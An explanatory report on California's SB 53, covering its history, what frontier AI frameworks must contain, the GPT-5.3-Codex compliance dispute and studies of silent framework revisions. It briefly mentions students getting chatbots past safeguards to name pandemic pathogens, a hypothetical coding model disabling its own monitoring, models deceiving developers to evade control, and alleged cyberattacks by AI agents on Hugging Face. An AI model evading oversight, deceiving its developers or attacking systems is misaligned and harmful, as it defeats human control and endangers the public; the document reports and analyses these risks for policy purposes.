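# California SB 53: the rules on publishing and changing frontier AI safety frameworks

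## From the SB 1047 veto to the signing of SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a law on the safety practices of companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act requires the largest of these companies to publish a document describing how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, to follow it, and to explain publicly any material change they make to it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill a few months after Newsom vetoed a much more demanding one, SB 1047, and much of what the Act leaves out is a result of that veto.

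### Safety frameworks before the Act

A safety framework is a company's written plan for recognising when a model has become dangerous and deciding what to do about it. Its main component is a set of capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the company promises to have certain safeguards ready by then. For example, a threshold might be the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for this ability before release. If a model has it, the company holds the model back until it has added filters that block such requests and improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model responds.

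The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, describes a classroom exercise at MIT that helps explain why legislators worried about this ability. Within an hour, students got past the safeguards of various chatbots and identified four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders.

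In the United States these documents were voluntary until the Act took effect. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar policies. A company could rewrite its policy whenever it liked, or release a model without following it. The experts who later advised Newsom pointed out that such a release "may not violate any existing laws". In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

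### Who and what the Act covers

The Act classifies developers by the amount of computation used to train their models and by their annual revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

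Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a company's written technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes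 risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A framework can therefore comply with the Act without addressing election deepfakes, biased decisions or job losses.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

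### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, went well beyond disclosure. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol that included cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the system down fully, and reasonable measures against critical harm. The developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm before releasing it, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance.

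The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted versions of the resulting records, and the Attorney General could have requested the full versions. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set audit standards and updated the range of models covered. Penalties would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30 percent for a repeat.

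Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. The bill selected models by cost and scale, and he argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so even basic functions of a large system would have to meet strict standards.

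In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he first wanted evidence from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

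### The working group and the new bill

To get that evidence, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but took a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, companies know the most about their own models and should disclose what they know, while outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protections provide a check on those disclosures. As a historical warning, the group cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

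Until then, SB 53 had not included rules on safety frameworks. Wiener had introduced it on 7 January 2025, and by the summer it contained protections for whistleblowers in AI companies and a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the framework rules were added. That vote appears at the top of later legislative analyses, but it is not evidence of support for the framework rules, which are now the most important part of the Act.

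Senator Scott Wiener added the framework rules on 8 July. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release his office issued the next day, presented them as a way to put the working group's recommendations into law. The rules would also turn the voluntary safety-testing promises of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties. This draft already included the duty to publish and justify a material modification within 30 days, which changed little in later drafts apart from the document's name.

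Other parts of the bill changed considerably. The July column below is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for the 16 July hearing, with the changes the committee made there. The penalty figure comes from the September analysis.

| Point | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which a developer must publish a framework | $100 million | $500 million |
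| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Detail in the framework | Describe procedures "in specific detail" | Describe how the company "approaches" each topic |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of models | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
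| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

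Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The casualty threshold fell by half. The final text also adds a yearly review and requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, words that do not appear in the committee's summary of the 8 July draft.

For the framework rules, the most important change is probably the loss of the annual audits, which would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol. That work now falls to the Attorney General, employees who come forward, and outsiders who compare what a company published with what it did. The change on cyberattacks is also large, though easy to overlook. If a criminal gang used a model as a skilled assistant to bring down a power grid, and stayed in control throughout, the attack would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk no matter how many people died.

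### Supporters and opponents in 2025

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, AI safety organisations and the University of California backed it. Anthropic was the only frontier model developer to register support. Meta, Google and OpenAI appear on neither side of the committee's September register, and no venture capital firm appears among the opponents. Trade associations made the industry's case against the bill.

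Anthropic wrote that it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the technical mandates in SB 1047. It argued mainly that, without a law, competition could give companies with increasingly powerful models growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, whereas a common duty would hold every large developer to what the more careful ones already did. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, since it already published the required kind of policy and would have had less to change than a rival without one. But the argument does not depend on that interest, and it addresses the problem that a company could drop a voluntary commitment as soon as it became burdensome.

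OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August without naming SB 53 (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the EU code, and it already worked with the federal centre, so the proposal would have left it with little or nothing more to do in California. Lehane argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that arrangements such as the federal centre and the EU code allow for tests that a state cannot run, including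 ones that require sensitive information and national security expertise.

The final text gave OpenAI little of what it had asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as equivalent to state requirements if they are at least as strict. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this could be the start of a national standard on incident reporting. The section on framework duties has no such clause and does not recognize the EU code. The Act overrides city and county rules on the same subject, but this prevents a patchwork of rules only within California. Wiener's office responded to the call for federal rules alone by noting that the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 weeks earlier to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill.

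In the dispute over size, the trade associations took up Newsom's own argument. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it, wrote jointly that small companies can also build powerful and risky models. They named the Chinese company DeepSeek and quoted the working group's view that thresholds based on a company's characteristics are "generally undesirable".

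The sponsors instead stressed that the bill spared smaller companies and that the state could update its thresholds, according to their letter, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The final text did not resolve the associations' objection. It raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions still fit. The law Newsom signed selects by size, as SB 1047 did, and adds a revenue test. He presumably accepted it because its duties were much lighter.

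Complaints about burden had more effect. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that companies would have to plan in impractical detail for every conceivable misuse, that startups would suffer most, and that "catastrophic risk" was too vague. It was responding to an earlier draft, and also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that is not in the final text. The sponsors answered that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" and that the bill set no technical standards. By September the Legislature had addressed most of the complaint by raising the revenue threshold and loosening the description of what a framework must contain. It also made the definition of catastrophic risk more specific, though the definition still depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

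The result on trade secrets was mixed. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, a requirement the associations had also opposed. The bill kept the confidential summaries on internal use, which are due every three months unless a company sets another reasonable schedule.

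In the joint letter, the associations also asked for a 60-day period to correct violations before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. Both requests concerned the 5 September text. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of every action on the bill, shows no later amendment, so the associations got neither change.

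The same September amendments also drew the opposite criticism, that the bill had become too weak. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended no change to address this, but its analyst, John Bennett, described the enforcement as "much more lenient" than in SB 1047. He also noted that the deleted audit requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) had lost whistleblower protection.

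He also compared the bill with New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses there and was awaiting the governor's decision. The New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California's, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53's sponsors had presented its low burden as a merit, and the final text did not address this criticism. The criticism is serious because the deleted audits would have provided much of the verification in "trust but verify".

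### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives 45 to 7, a count from the same evening, before the roll call was available. The Senate then had to accept the Assembly's changes, and did so on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). No senator had opposed the bill in May, before it contained the framework rules.

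Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described the law as "commonsense guardrails" on frontier model development that would help build public trust while innovation continued.

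## What a company must publish and follow

The first subdivision of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics.

### The four verbs

A company's framework must set out its protocols in writing. An unwritten practice among the safety staff does not count, however good it is.

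"Implement" and "comply with" overlap, and the Act defines neither. On the most natural reading, a company implements a framework by setting up the tests, teams and approval steps it describes, and complies with it by doing what it requires each time. If a company had a working review board but released a model that its framework prohibited, it would have implemented the framework without complying with it. The Act's ban on false statements also lists "implementation" and "compliance" separately, which suggests that legislators meant different things by them.

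"Comply with" is the most important of the four verbs, because it turns promises a company chose to make into duties under state law. It is easy to miss because the official digest at the head of the California Legislature's enacted bill mentions only writing, implementing and publishing, although the operative text includes all four.

Publishing means putting the framework on the company's own website. No agency has to approve the text first, or judge whether it is adequate.

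### The ten topics

Four of the topics concern recognising a dangerous model and deciding what to do with it. The company must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies depending on the results, and how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The fourth topic is internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, a coding model with access to the company's systems might disable the software that monitors it before any customer has used the model.

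The company must also explain in its framework how it takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations. It must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by staff or outsiders, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. Finally, it must explain when it updates the framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework.

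The Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. It does not name a capability at which a company must act, a test it must run or a safeguard it must have, and each company chooses its own thresholds. A company could probably satisfy the requirement on third parties by writing that it consults outside experts when it sees fit, and perhaps even by writing that it does not consult them. This fits poorly with the legislature's own finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, because the Act standardises only the topics and lets each company decide what to say about them.

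The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but not for committing to too little. Because the audit requirement was deleted from the bill, the state also has no routine way to find out when a company breaks a commitment. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, makes this criticism among others.

### Redactions and the five-year rule

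A company may redact text from any document it publishes under the section to protect trade secrets or security, or to comply with another federal or state law. These documents include the transparency reports that accompany new models. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The retention rule lets an investigator compare the published version with the company's original. But the section does not require the company to send the full text to anyone, so the investigator would have to obtain it, which may be slow. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over a different matter, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of messages.

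A company that redacts part of its framework must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original. It can also avoid these duties by leaving the material out of the framework, because the Act does not say how detailed a framework must be.

### How much companies had promised before the Act

Shortly before the Act took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies promised when no law set a minimum. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' voluntary frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning.

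Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
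| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These figures measure how far the frameworks fell short of a demanding benchmark that SB 53 does not impose, so a company could score 8 percent and still comply with the Act. The scores also reflect what companies wrote, and a company may be more careful in practice.

The findings on wording are more relevant to a company's duty to follow its own framework. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, and noted that what would violate SB 53 was legally unclear.

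Some companies also tied their commitments to what rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Under a clause like this, the safeguards a company must use can change even if the framework's text does not.

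The level of detail in frameworks was still under discussion in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which Ziosi wrote with twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One co-author, Cuéllar, co-led the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. The level of detail matters because government bodies would have little to verify in a framework made up of general statements.

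### Statutory frameworks and voluntary policies

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, a new document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic said in its announcement that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

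OpenAI (2026) made a similar split on 28 May, almost five months after the Act took effect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under the Act. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains in place as the foundation of the company's own approach.

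Having two documents is practical because the Preparedness Framework and the Act define risks differently. The Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while the Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The Framework also leaves nuclear and radiological weapons, which the Act's definition includes, outside its main categories as a subject for further research.

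SB 53 does not require a company to state which of its documents is its statutory framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither the list nor the titles establish which document each company treats as the statutory one. Meta's title matches the Act's term, but Meta was using it by April 2025, before SB 53 contained any framework rules.

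The duties to comply with the framework and to publish and justify material modifications apply only to the frontier AI framework. Anthropic wrote that the Act ensures companies cannot quietly abandon their safety commitments once models become more capable or competition intensifies. That is true of commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework. If a commitment appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can argue that breaking it does not violate the duty to comply, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

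The Attorney General could answer that a company's label does not decide whether a policy is a frontier AI framework. The Act defines the term by content, and a detailed voluntary policy may well fit the definition. OpenAI makes this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and by referring readers of the statutory document to the other for details of how it approves deployments. But the Act requires "a" framework, and a company that has published one covering all ten topics has a good case that its other policies remain voluntary.

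### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over the meaning of "comply with" arose in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its separate document for SB 53. It concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. A model at this level can remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

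Among the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires for a High rating in cybersecurity are safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". That item contains no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, the framework warns that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction.

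The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguard too. It had already written in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous", that it meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

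The plain wording of the requirement favours The Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. There would be little need to list this if a model without autonomy were exempt from the requirement. OpenAI's reading does have some basis, because safeguards exist to address risks and the only misalignment risk described in that row depends on autonomy.

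A second table in the framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is rated High in any main category, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in two. However, the table lists this report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that the same condition applies to it, and the question remains unresolved.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this capability on the substitute tests, and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the capability was absent, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

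Some evidence in the system card supports the group's position. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That is much less than carrying out an attack unaided, but it makes it harder to assume that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability, but treated autonomy as absent because the tests had not shown it.

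The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it conceded would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed more protection than this monitoring provided. The group also argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

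The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public outcome is known. The state's November suit against OpenAI is about a July cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but its caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

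It is unclear who decides what an ambiguous framework means, because the Act has no rule for this. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not a contract, and a judge may be reluctant to penalise a company over a sentence with two plausible meanings. If courts accepted the company's later explanation, the company would have to follow only what it said it had meant.

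Vague wording also protects a company from later complaints. The Preparedness Framework attached a named safeguard to a named level of capability, so The Midas Project could check whether OpenAI had followed it. The Frontier Governance Framework has a tier for nearly the same cyber capability, but it promises only "appropriate" mitigations and applies OpenAI's risk process to internal use only "in some cases". An outsider would struggle to bring the same complaint under this text. It is unknown whether OpenAI had the dispute in mind when it wrote the document, which also had to satisfy European rules.

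Some of OpenAI's promises are still firm enough to enforce. The company commits to running a set of evaluations on every covered model before deployment, and skipping them would be a breach on any reading. It also commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added further mitigations. That promise would be hard to enforce except in an extreme case, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

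## How a company may change its framework

A company can rewrite a promise in its framework that it no longer wants to keep. Section 22757.12(b) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

### The yearly review

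A company must review its framework every year, but it may leave the text unchanged if it sees no need for changes. Some legal summaries make the duty sound stricter by leaving out the law's phrase "as appropriate". Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes a duty to review and update the framework at least annually, and the law firm Davis Polk also describes a yearly update.

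A company does not have to publish the results of its review or announce that it held one, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that left its framework unchanged has reviewed it. The Act does not specify whether "once per year" means each calendar year or every twelve months. On either reading, the first review of a framework published just before the Act took effect is due around the end of 2026.

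The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a company without such criteria does not have to invent them. A company that does name triggers has to act on them, because the duty to comply covers the whole framework. For example, xAI (2025) wrote in its framework of 30 December 2025 that it would update the document before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents. If xAI launched such a capability without an update, it would arguably be violating its framework, even if the old text was still adequate.

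### What counts as material, and what the Act leaves out

The Act does not define "material modification". Its definition of a frontier model includes the phrase "material modifications", but there it refers to further training. A court might borrow the test from securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By that standard, correcting a typing error would not be material, but dropping a safety test before release would be. A series of small changes is harder to judge, because each may be immaterial on its own and the Act has no rule for assessing them together.

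The Act sets no standard for a company's justification for changing its framework. One sentence about new evidence or stronger competition might be enough, and it does not have to convince anyone. A company may weaken a commitment as freely as strengthen one, without advance notice or agency approval. It does not have to list what it changed or keep the old version online. The five-year retention rule applies only to redacted information.

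### A weakening from decision to publication

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model above its biological weapons threshold until outside experts have tested the safeguards. A rival is about to release a similar model, and outside testing is slow. On 1 March, the company's leadership approves new wording that commits the company only to "consider" outside testing. On 10 March, the company releases a model above the threshold without an outside test, while its website still shows the old text. It publishes the new text and a justification on 31 March, the last permitted day if the 30 days run from the approval.

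| Date | Event | Version that binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | The published framework requires outside testing | Old |
| 1 March | Leadership approves the weaker wording | Unclear |
| 10 March | The company releases the model without an outside test | Unclear |
| 31 March | The company publishes the new text and a justification | New |

Whether the release on 10 March was lawful depends on when a company "makes" a modification. If that happens when the company approves the new text, the weaker wording already applied, although the public learned of the change three weeks after the release. If it happens only when the company publishes the text, the old wording still applied and the company violated its framework.

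The 30-day period favours the first reading, that a change takes effect before it is published, since a company would hardly need 30 days to publish a text that had no effect until then. The second reading, that a change takes effect only on publication, fits the first subdivision better, because the company must comply with the same framework it publishes. It also fits the purpose of the Act, since outsiders cannot hold a company to a text they have not seen. Even on the first reading, a company that had changed its framework but not yet published the change would risk breaking the ban on false statements if it claimed to be following its published framework.

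After 31 March, the company can release similar models without outside tests. Nothing in the Act suggests that the revision would excuse a breach of the old text that happened before 1 March.

### How much companies disclose about their revisions

The Act requires a company to give a reason for a change but not to list what changed, so readers depend on what the company chooses to tell them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much they can learn this way. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, but Zhu could not find three known versions.

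Zhu then compared the commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 entries. A commitment is any statement that the company will or may do something. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. This use of "material" is narrower than the Act's, which concerns a modification to the framework as a whole.

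Each material change then received one of three labels, provided the company had published an account. A change was announced if someone reading only the account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. It was silent if the account did not identify it at all. Zhu calculated two rates from these labels:

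strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

In Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, Zhu found 21 material changes, of which Microsoft fully announced three, partly announced five and did not announce 13. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 18 out of 21, or 86 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 13 out of 21, or 62 percent. In one of the partly announced changes, Microsoft replaced a promise to discuss improvements to the framework every six months with one to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that reviews would become less frequent.

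The table gives Zhu's counts for the eight revisions that came with an account.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
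| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Longer accounts were not clearly more informative. The strict rate tended to be lower when a company listed more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

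Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 percent) loosened a commitment by weakening it, removing it or moving it to another document. Another 173 changes added entirely new commitments. With those included, loosened commitments make up just under half of all material changes.

On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were vaguer about the weakenings they mentioned. Zhu notes that this is not necessarily deliberate, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what is new.

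Publicly disclosing a change does not stop a company from weakening its framework. Meta changed its policy for models in its "high" risk category from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated this in its changelog.

The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one. Zhu's recheck of disputed entries moved the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate from 53 to 30. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the checks on it, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, their agreement with Zhu on the three labels fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about what counted as partly announced.

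The strict rate fell to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

The study is weaker evidence about SB 53 itself. Three of the eight revisions came before the Act took effect, and their combined strict rate was 60 percent, compared with 67 percent for the five that came after. Zhu notes that the duty to justify changes "coincided with no reduction in silence", but also that there are too few revisions to show cause. The Act may also not have covered some of the later revisions. Anthropic treats its policy as voluntary, and it is unclear whether the Act covers Naver, a South Korean company.

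### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 was the largest in the study. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause training or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that implied commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it now only recommends protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states.

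Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards planned for more capable models alone. Anthropic replaced the old promises with a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

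In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn more public attention to the danger than a Risk Report will. They also feared that other companies would cut their own commitments without adding anything in return, and noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

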